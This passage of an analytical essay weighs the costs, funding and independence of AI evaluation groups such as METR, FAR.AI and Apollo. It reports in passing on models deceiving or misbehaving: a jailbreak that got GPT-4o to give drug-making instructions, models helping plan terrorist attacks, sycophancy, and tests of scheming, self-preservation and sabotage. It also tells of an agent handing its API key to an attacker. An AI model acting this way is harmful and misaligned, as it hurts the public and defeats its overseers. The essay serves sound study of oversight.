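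Credit for much of METR's recent work also has to be divided between partners. In October 2026 METR published a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that one METR employee and one Redwood employee had carried out over three weeks. Giving each organisation half the credit seems reasonable. The right split is less obvious for MirrorCode or *Deep Ignorance*, where the partners may have contributed ideas, computing and labour in quite different proportions.

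### Unequal papers and late results

According to *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review*, FAR.AI's researchers thought of an attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o one morning, carried it out that afternoon, and by evening had the model giving detailed instructions for making illegal drugs. The review lists this attack and FAR.AI's attempts to defend Go programs among the highlights of the organisation's 12 papers. The Go work probably cost far more because it involved repeated rounds of training, and readers can reasonably disagree about which was more useful.

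A low-cost result can also depend on models that another organisation paid to train. In July 2021 OpenAI released a set of image-generating models. Six days later, according to EleutherAI, a member of its community had used them to build a system that made pictures from written descriptions. The member's own work cost almost nothing, but it would have been impossible in six days without the models OpenAI had already trained.

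If a few successes provide most of the value, an average over all outputs is a poor guide to any of them. Suppose one output is worth 100 units, another is worth 10, and eight are worth 1 each, for a total of 118. If completion of the best one slips from December to January, the value of that year's output falls by 85%, while spending barely changes. METR may be close to this case, since its time-horizon measure and the idea behind responsible scaling policies have probably had more influence than most of its other work combined.

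Results often appear well after the money is spent. In December 2023 METR offered to pay for tasks on which to test AI agents, and in May 2024 it advertised for engineers to work on evaluations of AI research. It published its first time-horizon paper in 2025. Some of the $8.2 million it spent in 2024 probably paid for that paper, so a strict calendar-year comparison would not match that spending with the paper.

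Some uses of a result may come later. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) called the method of its programmer trial a promising way to get early warning that AI was automating research. An assessment of METR at the end of 2025 could not have counted the trial's use against Anthropic's staff survey in May 2026.

New groups look especially expensive or cheap depending on which year's budget is used. Timaeus, a research group founded in October 2023, began with four people and $145,000. By the end of 2024 it had eight people and about $2.5 million for the following year. It said that much of its progress had been in building its team, collaborations and infrastructure, which should help it produce more later. Its 2024 output per dollar would look about seventeen times higher measured against its initial budget than against its 2025 funding.

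Averaging over three to five years would reduce these problems, but most of the organisations haven't kept separate accounts for that long.

### The groups that failed

People write about these four organisations because developers and governments use their work, so comparing only these four leaves out groups that spent money and produced little. Suppose donors give ten groups $2 million each. Three produce ten outputs each, and seven close without producing any. The three survivors spent $200,000 per output, but the donors spent $20 million on 30 outputs, or about $667,000 each.

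Published surveys of the field can also omit abandoned work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (technicalities, Stag and colleagues, 2024) lists research agendas that were still active that year. The list helps people find current work, but when researchers abandon an agenda, it drops off the list, along with any record of what it cost.

Failures inside a surviving organisation are less of a problem, because its annual spending includes them. Apollo Research admitted that some projects in its first year were too ambitious, which caused delays and inefficiency. Apollo's costs include the salaries for that work even if it led to no paper. They also include pay for time spent on fundraising, which Apollo Research (2024) said took up a lot of its leaders' time. Dividing a whole year's spending by output is therefore fairer than adding up the costs of successful projects, which would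 leave out failures and fundraising.

### Which costs should a donor count?

Recorded spending is still the right starting point for a donor deciding where to give the next dollar, because the donor doesn't pay for OpenAI's tokens or volunteers' time. If those remain free, METR can produce another output with $0.82 million of donations in the illustrative example, even though the full cost is $1.22 million. An organisation that attracts free help gives its donors more for their money, and charity evaluators should give it credit for that.

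The donor still has to ask whether the free help will grow with the organisation. If developers are unwilling to give METR any more tokens, METR will have to buy $0.4 million of inputs for its eleventh project, and the donor's cost will rise to $1.22 million. Past averages don't show whether this will happen, or whether someone else would have funded the work anyway. Longview, a philanthropic adviser whose pooled funds have supported METR, considers an organisation's budget and track record together with how likely it is to get the money elsewhere. For its Emerging Challenges Fund, Longview also asks whether a project would benefit from having a variety of donors.

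A government that wants to build its own version of METR needs the larger figure, which includes costs that others bear, because it can't assume developers will give it the same help. Anyone asking whether society is getting good value needs that figure too. The UK AI Security Institute funds METR and has worked with EleutherAI on *Deep Ignorance*, so British taxpayers bear some of these costs whether or not the charities record them.

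Supporters of the small groups can fairly point out that developers also use resources they don't pay for. OpenAI received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and nine of the first ten researchers it approached accepted jobs at a fraction of what they could have earned at Google or Microsoft. Developers also use free software, receive METR's assessments without paying, and hire people EleutherAI has trained.

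Developers' figures therefore need correcting as well as the small groups', but the correction matters much less for a developer. OpenAI has spent more than $100 million on training a single model, so if all of METR's 2024 spending had gone on free work for OpenAI, it would have added at most 8% to the cost of that model. Four million dollars of free tokens and access would have added almost 50% to METR's spending that year.

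## The case that outsiders supply what developers and governments cannot

Donors support the work of METR, FAR.AI and EleutherAI, although developers and governments use it and have far more money. A well-known economic theory explains how a small group that cares a great deal can end up paying, though it also seems to predict that the richer users would pay for most of the work.

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) tried to explain why the United States paid so much of the cost of NATO. Deterring an attack on one member protects the others, so defence is a public good within the alliance. Each government stops spending when another dollar of defence is worth less than a dollar to its own country, and it ignores what that dollar would be worth to its allies. The country that values defence most therefore spends the most, and its allies can cut back because its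 forces protect them for free.

The theory predicts that the alliance will spend too little in total, and that the largest member's share of the costs will exceed its share of the benefits. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across fourteen members, Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a country's economy and the share of it spent on defence. Portugal was an exception, with a small economy and a share of 7.7%. Zeckhauser later attributed this to its colonies, which gave Portugal a reason of its own to pay for an army.

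In Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances, the "larger" member is the one that places a higher value on the shared good, which need not be the richer one. If two countries are equally rich and one is more worried about the enemy, the worried one pays more than its share. By analogy, the greater wealth of developers and governments does not mean that they would pay for AI evaluation while small donors enjoyed it for free.

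### A worked example

Suppose donors and a developer both benefit from independent evaluation. Each side's benefit is b × ln(G), where G is the total amount of evaluation, ln is the natural logarithm, and b measures how much that side values evaluation. Each extra unit is therefore worth less than the one before. A unit costs 1, and each side pays for what it buys.

When there are G units, one more costs 1 and is worth about b/G to a side, so each side keeps buying until G equals its own b. If b is 8 for the donors and 5 for the developer, the donors buy until there are eight units. Another unit would then be worth only 5/8, or 0.625, to the developer, which is less than it costs, so the developer buys none and the donors supply all eight.

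The efficient total, counting both sides' benefits, is 13 units, where (8 + 5)/G equals 1. The donors pay the full cost of the eight units but receive 62% of the benefit, and nobody buys the other five units, which would have been worth buying.

| Arrangement | Units | Donors' net benefit | Developer's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side buys what it wants | 8 | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| Donors pay 8, developer pays 5 | 13 | 12.5 | 7.8 |
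| Donors pay 11, developer pays 2 | 13 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Donors refuse to pay anything | 5 | 12.9 | 3.0 |

The developer would reject the second arrangement, even though it splits the cost in proportion to the benefits, because it is better off with free evaluation. Both the developer and the donors would accept the third. Any agreement on 13 units in which the developer pays between about 1.1 and 2.4 leaves both sides better off than no agreement.

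The donors would do best by refusing to pay, because the developer would then buy five units itself, but the developer would have to believe their refusal. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed the same problem in alliances, where the country that values defence most also loses most by withholding its contribution, so its threats to do so are hard to believe.

These results depend on the donors acting together. If they were eight people acting separately, each with a b of 1, none would buy anything once the developer had bought its five units, and the developer would pay for everything. A few large foundations and pooled funds supply much of the money in this field, so treating donors as one actor is plausible. The example also leaves out wealth, which Olson and Zeckhauser thought was probably very important in practice.

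In practice, several parties help fund AI evaluation and alignment work. Developers give METR tokens, and Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund it. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, which according to UK AISI awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Developers also pay for testing inside their own companies, which brings them private benefits such as a better product. METR refuses developers' money, so the absence of payments from them is not evidence that they are unwilling to pay.

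The example makes the small organisations look less cost-effective. Without the donors, the developer would have bought five units. The donors paid for eight but raised the total by only three, so each added unit cost them about 2.7 instead of 1. This assumes the developer's five units would have been just as good. If a developer's evaluation of itself is no substitute for an outsider's, all eight units count as added.

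### Whether a developer can vouch for itself

Developers benefit from announcing that their model is safe whether or not it is, so the public learns very little from the announcement. If 80 of 100 models are safe and every developer says its own is, a listener who hears this about a particular model should still think there is an 80% chance that it is safe.

Now suppose that an outsider tests all 100 models, catches half of the 20 dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Ninety models pass, and 80 of them (89%) are safe. If the outsider catches only two dangerous models, 98 pass and 82% of them are safe, so an honest outsider who is bad at finding problems adds almost nothing.

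The argument for outside evaluation is strongest when the findings favour the developer reporting them, because people have more reason to believe a developer that reports something bad about its own model or something good about a competitor's. The argument also applies to governments. DSIT, the department responsible for the UK institute, commissioned an outside review of the institute's risk assessment methods at a cost of about £64,000.

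These arguments don't require the outsider to be a nonprofit, but the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave a reason in 1980 for preferring one. A seller can profit by cheating buyers who cannot check what they are getting. A nonprofit is barred from paying profits to owners, so the people who run it gain less from cheating, and buyers have more reason to trust it. This reasoning seems to fit AI evaluation well, because very few readers can repeat METR's tests and some of METR's evidence is secret.

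Other scholars have narrowed or rejected this argument. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* distinguishes donors from customers, and accepts unverifiable quality as part of the explanation only for nonprofits that depend on donations. *Agents Without Principals* argues that a ban on distributing profits cannot help anyone choose between two nonprofits, since it applies to both. It adds that an organisation without shareholders may waste money or spend it on things its supporters would not have wanted. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies.

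Legal form seems to matter much less to customers than to donors. Donors to METR cannot easily tell whether a salary or a computing bill was necessary, and they would probably give less if any surplus could go to shareholders. Among customers, OpenAI announced its agreement with Apollo ten months after Apollo said it was becoming a public benefit corporation, and the European Commission chose a consultancy, Technopolis Group, to assess the social risks of general-purpose AI.

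The UK institute's purchases support the same conclusion. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) weights one contract's criteria at 70% quality, 20% price and 10% social value, with no separate weight for being a nonprofit. But the winner was Rethink Priorities UK, which appears to be the British arm of the charity that sponsored Apollo.

Managers of a nonprofit evaluator receive no dividends, but they may still want the next contract, a higher salary or continued access to a developer's models. For someone reading an evaluation, who paid for it and who could stop its publication matter more than whether the evaluator is a nonprofit.

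### Why governments buy the work in

The EU's AI Act lets the European AI Office evaluate general-purpose models. The Commission can require developers to reduce risks and can restrict a model's availability. But the office still needed help to use these powers. The European Commission asked contractors, in its tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, to run workshops on how each type of harm might happen, build evaluation tools, carry out complex tests on request and brief it on new developments.

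The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued the six-lot tender at €9.08 million. According to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, the total included €2 million for hacking, €1.8 million each for loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and €1.2 million for manipulation.

FAR.AI won the weapons lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes a three-year project with two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors. If the consortium receives the full €1.8 million, the six organisations will get an average of €100,000 a year each, which is less than one researcher costs. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. METR has a contract with the AI Office on loss of control, which is the subject of another lot.

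Specialist skill is the best-documented reason for these purchases. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires people who understand such weapons, and an office may need several kinds of expert for only a few weeks each. SecureBio, which does this work in FAR.AI's consortium, had previously won a contract from the US government's CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). UK AISI has offered £950,000 for chemistry and biology test questions, marking schemes, and experts who could both answer the questions and grade the answers.

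Governments also pay outsiders to get work done faster. In October 2024 the UK institute wanted to "massively increase" its number of evaluations, according to DSIT (2025), and paid a company called Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer a fund for outside evaluations. Two months later it hired the consultancy Capgemini for £1.875 million to help develop the market for safety research. The institute said it wanted "flexibility and pace" (UK AISI, 2025). Both contracts ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the British government's financial year. Contractors may have appealed partly because a department can spend money on them before a deadline more easily than it can recruit staff.

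Employing people is a related difficulty. The institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review written by experts from many countries. DSIT said in *International Resource* (2025) that it needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay these experts.

Pay is probably a reason too, though there is less evidence for it. The top salaries METR has advertised are far above what civil servants normally earn. But Apollo Research said in 2024 that it had lost candidates to industry because it could not match their salary expectations or make firm offers quickly enough. It still grew from seven to fifteen staff in about eight months and won its contract with the UK institute.

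Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, says in *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that the British, American and European agencies all need outside expertise just to meet their basic mandates. It was explaining its own grants, so it had a reason to stress the need. The description fits the AI Office, which acquired enforcement powers in August 2026 before it had the capacity to use them fully. It fits the UK institute less well, since the institute has more than 100 technical staff.

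Competition for the institute's contracts is another reason to doubt that it depends on any particular supplier. Rethink Priorities UK won its contract, for research and evaluations on hacking and autonomy, against seventeen other bids. The contract was worth up to £5 million, twice the initial estimate. Thirteen of the eighteen bids came from small or medium-sized organisations. The institute therefore had a choice, though some of the bidders may not have been good enough.

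In Europe, donors have also paid for evaluations that a government needs. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 to develop manipulation evaluations for the AI Office's consortium. It also gave Apart Research, a small research organisation, $200,000 for a six-month team to produce similar evaluations before the office's new powers took effect. Together, the grants come to roughly half of the €1.2 million listed for the manipulation lot.

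This is close to the worked example, with the AI Office in the developer's place. Donors cared enough to pay, so the EU could get more evaluation than it had budgeted for. Otherwise, the office might have found the money itself, or it might have started enforcing the rules with weaker tests. The second seems more likely, given how little time it had.

The AI Office wanted to keep some of the new tools private to the Commission. This makes sense for a regulator, for the same reason that METR keeps most of its tasks private. But the private tools will not be a public good in the way that METR's published methods are, which weakens the argument for having donors pay for those tools.

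### What the large bodies did themselves

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house evaluations on models the other had already released. Each company relaxed some of its models' safety filters so that the tests could run. They exchanged results before publishing them on the same day in August. A developer could thus get independent testing without a charity, from a rival with hundreds of researchers and an interest in finding faults.

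In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's half of the exercise. They mainly used an AI agent, based on a Claude model, that played a user and invented difficult situations for the model under test. The scores came from around 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another copy of Claude graded the conversations, usually without being told which model was under test.

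None of the models was egregiously misaligned, but all behaved in worrying ways in some of the simulations. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. OpenAI's o3 often behaved as well as Anthropic's best public models or better, though it refused harmless requests somewhat more often. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear, and some came to encourage users who seemed delusional.

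Anthropic had little to gain by praising a competitor's model, so its favourable finding about o3 is easy to believe. This makes the exercise a counterexample to the idea that only independent organisations can produce credible evaluations. Most small groups probably couldn't have afforded it, at least without free access to the models.

The exercise had limits that METR's work inside developers does not. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations, almost certainly because Bowman and colleagues had built their software for Claude. They could not test o3-pro, which did not work with that software, or use evaluations that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning when it evaluated that model. All the models tested in the exercise were already public, so the results came too late to affect decisions to release them.

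Some of these problems can be fixed, but a developer will not willingly show a rival its unreleased models, security arrangements or training methods, so competitors are poorly suited to the most sensitive work. Two companies that test each other repeatedly might also learn to go easy on each other, although there is no sign of this in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic expected exercises like this to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and the testers don't know the other company's models well. It thought that publishing test materials would often be easier to expand. Even this exercise had some outside help from Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, whom Bowman and colleagues thanked for facilitating it.

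Governments are a more serious alternative. The UK institute runs its own tests of models' hacking ability, and in 2026 it published a study of how quickly that ability was advancing. The study used METR's time horizon, but the institute could run the tests without METR. Governments also have an advantage on hacking because their intelligence agencies presumably know things they could not tell a charity.

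The institute's contract with Rethink Priorities UK also covers hacking, so the institute both does this work itself and buys it in. Still, if METR, Apollo, FAR.AI and EleutherAI had all closed in 2025, Britain would probably have lost little of its ability to test whether models can hack.

Governments are also getting better access to frontier models. According to Founders Pledge, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 directing the US government to evaluate the models' hacking abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. The EU can now require access by law, which no charity can do. But a government institute can lose political support. Founders Pledge thought support for Britain's institute had weakened, and gave $100,000 to a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, to help defend the country's work on AI safety.

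### What remains that only outsiders supplied

UK AISI applies a version of the counterfactual test when it awards grants. Its *AISI Challenge Fund* offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". An applicant can meet this condition by showing that it has no other funding, even if another group is about to do the same research.

The value inventors add also depends on how much sooner a method becomes available because of them. Suppose a new method is worth $1 million a year to its users, and someone else would have invented an equivalent 18 months later. Its inventors have added $1.5 million of value, even if people use their version for ten years.

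Apollo, for example, was perhaps only half a year ahead of a developer in testing for scheming. It published its study in December 2024, and by the following June Anthropic was using its own tests of blackmail, self-preservation and hidden sabotage on OpenAI's models. Apollo's contribution could be larger than this lead suggests, since its results may have been one of the reasons developers took the subject seriously.

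According to Founders Pledge, Google built its own manipulation evaluations after seeing the results of FAR.AI's persuasion tests. Google might have built them eventually anyway, since it was already the only major developer to track manipulation in its published safety framework. But FAR.AI probably made this happen sooner, and it also found a problem in a model that people were already using.

Evaluation software now seems fairly easy to replace. METR replaced its own system with one that the UK government gives away. There were fewer alternatives when EleutherAI started the Evaluation Harness, so its work on the project probably mattered more in the early years than it has recently.

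The time horizon is harder to dismiss. Frontier developers and the UK institute had the skills to do the human work behind METR's original study. It would have been a trivial expense for a developer, and the institute could have afforded it too, so lack of money or ability doesn't explain why METR did it first. Anthropic and the institute then used METR's figures. They might eventually have produced a measure of their own if METR's good, free one hadn't removed most of the reason to try.

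A developer's version would also have been less useful, because competitors would have suspected the developer of choosing tasks that suited its own models and might have refused to report results on those tasks. METR had no model to sell, so its chart could become a common reference for companies that do not trust one another. A government could have provided the same thing, and the UK institute was probably the most likely to.

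METR's work inside several developers at once is the hardest to replace. For the Frontier Risk Report, four developers showed METR information that none of them would have shown the other three. In early 2026 the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, and the UK institute, like METR, relied on voluntary cooperation. The institute might have obtained similar access, but a company may hesitate to give a government a frank account of its failures.

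The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are similar, though they involve only one company. Anthropic's staff could have found the weaknesses in its employee survey, and presumably some already knew about them. But they could not give the public an outsider's judgement of the argument, made after seeing the parts Anthropic had removed.

OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack, published the same day as METR and Redwood's, shows roughly what the public would have had without outsiders. METR and Redwood added an account of the agents' behaviour that OpenAI had not written. OpenAI could have asked someone else, and it has since made agreements with other groups too. But the public needed some competent outsider with access to the transcripts, and in the summer of 2026 there were probably only a handful of groups that OpenAI would have let in and others would have believed.

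## The case that they are too dependent and too weak to be relied on

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much larger role for organisations like METR. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access, and named METR as an example. He wanted AI progress to slow down and saw the evaluators as the way to verify any promise a developer made about its pace. They would also report incidents and help assess both a company's finished models and how it trains them.

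Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. Within days, critics replied that METR was too close to Anthropic and far too small for the job. If the critics are right, counting METR's reports overstates their value, because people read them largely for an outsider's judgement.

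### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, its staff can share information with METR's six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. With internal approval, it may still share those details when the stakes justify it.

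Of the three exceptions, architecture probably matters most for safety. Evaluators often rely on a model's chain of thought, and a change in architecture could make it harder to read or less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified if it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. An information barrier hides the six evaluators' work even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

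These terms are much better than the ones METR accepted from OpenAI in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of GPT-5.6 Sol. They are also better than what Anthropic offers other evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, and those in the top tier also get employee-like access. Only METR is in the top tier, so a defence of outside evaluation based on METR's terms doesn't yet apply to Anthropic's other evaluators.

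Working inside a company should let evaluators find problems that a test just before release would miss. Apollo argued in a September post, summarised on Apollo Research's *Our blog*, that testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Amodei wrote, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, that embedded evaluators could also check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow.

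### The critics' case

SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges claimed that METR is not meaningfully independent and doesn't have enough staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

Gyges's evidence for the first charge came from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works out of Constellation. Constellation is a Berkeley research centre that Redwood used to run, and it also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges praised METR for its candour but thought the disclosure understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and by that standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

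The three charges are more serious together. A small team can't read everything, so it has to rely on the developer's staff to tell it where to look. If those people are friends, the team will find it harder to suspect them of leaving something out. And if the team finds something bad, it knows it could lose access by publishing the finding. All of this could weaken METR's work even if everyone there is honest.

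Gyges objected most strongly to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors regulators place inside banks, and thought it looked like an attempt to evade real oversight. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked more generally whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position benefits from a reputation for caution, and admitting six outsiders is an easy way to get one.

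People who think the risks of AI are exaggerated make a different criticism. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He cited research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

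Sacks was attacking campaigners, whereas METR mainly publishes measurements. But his argument has some bearing on the small evaluators, because much of their money comes from a few donors who tend to believe that AI is dangerous. An organisation that depends on those donors has a reason to keep finding danger, or at least to keep looking for it.

Gyges fears that METR will be too easy on Anthropic, while Sacks's argument suggests that such groups will overstate the dangers of AI. Both could be true. METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before would satisfy a donor who is worried about AI. It also fits what Amodei had been saying for two months, and investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic planned to go public later that month.

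That finding is therefore weak evidence of independence, although it surprised METR's own researchers. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is better evidence, because METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim about automated research. That conclusion was embarrassing for Anthropic and of no obvious use to it.

### Money and other conflicts of interest

METR has strict rules on money and refuses both payment from frontier developers and gifts from their staff. It also says that its assessments disclose any conflict of interest it has been unable to remove. The policy worked as intended in the disclosure that Gyges used against METR, but disclosing a friendship doesn't make it easier to criticise the friend.

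Free tokens are the main exception. They don't enrich anyone at METR, but METR relies on them for more than evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them would slow much of METR's other work. Now that METR has $71 million in commitments, it could reduce this dependence by paying for the tokens it uses outside evaluations.

METR's rule on donations covers developers' employees, but the version on its website doesn't mention outside investors, who may also gain if a developer does well. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because donors rarely publish their private investments. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation supports work on AI safety, has said that the foundation holds his Anthropic shares, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The foundation's latest available tax filing groups private investments into broad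 categories and doesn't name Anthropic. METR's list of supporters doesn't include the foundation, but the list is incomplete. The public record therefore doesn't establish that those shares pay for METR's work. METR could settle the question by asking its largest donors what they hold in frontier developers and publishing the answers.

FAR.AI caps the share of its revenue that comes from for-profit developers at 10%. If its annual revenue were $10 million, at most $1 million could come from them, and FAR.AI could lose that much without closing. The cap applies to all these developers together, so no single one can become a major source of income. FAR.AI also promises to disclose what share of its revenue they provide.

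FAR.AI's confidentiality terms are a bigger concern than the money. According to *We are committed to transparency*, it may sign non-disclosure agreements and let clients own the work it does for them under contract. It keeps the right to publish findings that reveal nothing confidential, and has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It will delay publication to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors. It will never sign away its freedom to comment on models that are already public.

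Those rules protect FAR.AI's public research quite well. They are less help to someone who wants to know whether an unreleased model is safe, because FAR.AI might find a serious fault and be unable to mention it until the release. FAR.AI says it may contact an oversight body in some cases, but admits that non-disclosure agreements can limit what it reports publicly.

Apollo Research has the most obvious commercial conflict. It raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y to build monitoring products, and it is looking first for customers at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. The developers it evaluates are therefore among its most natural customers. An evaluator that hopes to sell a monitoring tool to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and may also have a reason to stress risks that the tool would reduce.

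Apollo has responded by keeping its product team separate from its research and reserving board seats for people who may put its mission first. One of the three current seats is a mission seat, and two would be if the board grew to six. Either way, mission directors would hold a third of the votes, so they could object to a decision but be outvoted. In November 2025 Apollo also published its norms on conflicts of interest, which is useful, but only Apollo can enforce them.

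### How auditors and bank examiners compare

Companies pay their own financial auditors, so payment alone can't make an evaluator unreliable. In the United States, the law requires a listed company to have an audit, and a committee of its board appoints the auditor, so the executives don't choose who checks their accounts. Auditors can't own shares in the company or sell it most kinds of consulting. The partner in charge has to hand over after five years, and a public regulator inspects the audit firms.

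METR is stricter about payment than the rules for auditors require, but it has little equivalent to their other protections. The developer decides whether to have an assessment and who carries it out. Nobody routinely inspects METR's work, and METR has no outside authority to turn to if a developer withholds something. Apollo's plan to sell software to companies like those it evaluates would be hard to reconcile with the rules for auditors.

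Bank examiners are in a much stronger position. They work for the government, the law gives them access to a bank's records, and their agencies can order the bank to change its practices. Clubic reported that Anthropic admits its comparison with bank examiners is imperfect.

However, METR is freer than a bank examiner to publish its findings. Examiners keep most of their findings confidential, but they can still be effective because their agencies can act on those findings privately. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence comes almost entirely from what it publishes, and a redaction weakens it more than it would weaken a regulator.

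| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors and governments, plus free tokens from developers | Anthropic | METR's findings, with limited redactions |
| FAR.AI working for a developer | The developer, within the 10% cap | The developer | Findings that reveal nothing confidential |
| Auditor of a listed US company | The company | The company, under a legal duty to have an audit | An opinion on the published accounts |
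| US bank examiner | A government agency, often using compulsory charges on banks | The law | Very little, apart from formal orders |

Anthropic's arrangement with the consultancy Accenture looks more like an ordinary audit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. At $200 million, either company's annual share would be nearly three times METR's whole $71 million, though the money may pay for more than evaluation.

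Accenture also uses Claude Code more than any other Anthropic customer, so the two companies already have a commercial relationship to protect. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator itself, but that neither existed yet. Stanciuc added that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

Accenture can therefore supply the people that METR lacks, but it has conflicts of interest that METR avoids. Anthropic could reasonably use both, with Accenture doing the large volume of routine testing and METR checking a sample of it.

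If METR applied an accountant's rules on personal relationships and excluded everyone with a close friend at a developer, it might have few experts left. The people who can evaluate frontier models mostly learned how in the same small community as the people who build them, and often in the same companies. A more practical rule would keep staff off assessments of any developer where they have a close friend, and METR could apply it more easily as it grew.

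### Six people in a frontier developer

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, welcomed the access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He warned that METR's team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports, and that something would go unreviewed. He noted that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice.

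This matters most when a problem is rare. Suppose METR's team can read only 5% of a developer's incident reports and picks them at random. If a single report reveals the problem, the team has a 5% chance of finding it. If 50 reports reveal it, the chance of reading at least one of them is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Six people can therefore be quite good at detecting a widespread failure but nearly useless at finding a rare one, and catastrophic risk from AI could take either form.

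The calculation assumes a random sample, so access matters a great deal to a small team. OpenAI itself chose the 285 transcripts it first gave the Hugging Face investigators. Employee-like access should let METR's team choose what to read. Using AI to search the documents could raise the 5% considerably, but the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation made errors that people were slow to notice.

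Other security specialists quoted by Global Security Mag were more positive. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security said people had been asking for exactly this kind of oversight. Krell's test was whether Anthropic would admit more evaluators as its models became more capable, and he thought people should treat METR's findings as the results of a pilot until it did. Krell's position seems right, and it doesn't conflict with Strand's view that the access is an improvement.

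### METR's own security

METR's security record in 2026 also bears on whether it can handle this role. METR (2026) described two attacks by outsiders on its systems and called both near-misses.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that an AI had largely written. A fault in the app silently switched off its login check and left the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app, asked one of the agents for its API key (a code that gives access to a developer's models), and used the key for three weeks. The credits the attacker used would have cost about $600,000, 1.5 times what OpenAI supplied for the whole Hugging Face investigation.

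METR took so long to notice partly because it normally uses huge numbers of tokens and sees many strange errors when it tests unreleased models. The developer had also provided the credits free, so there was no bill to alert METR, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key. Free resources make METR's budget go further, but in this case they also removed an ordinary financial control.

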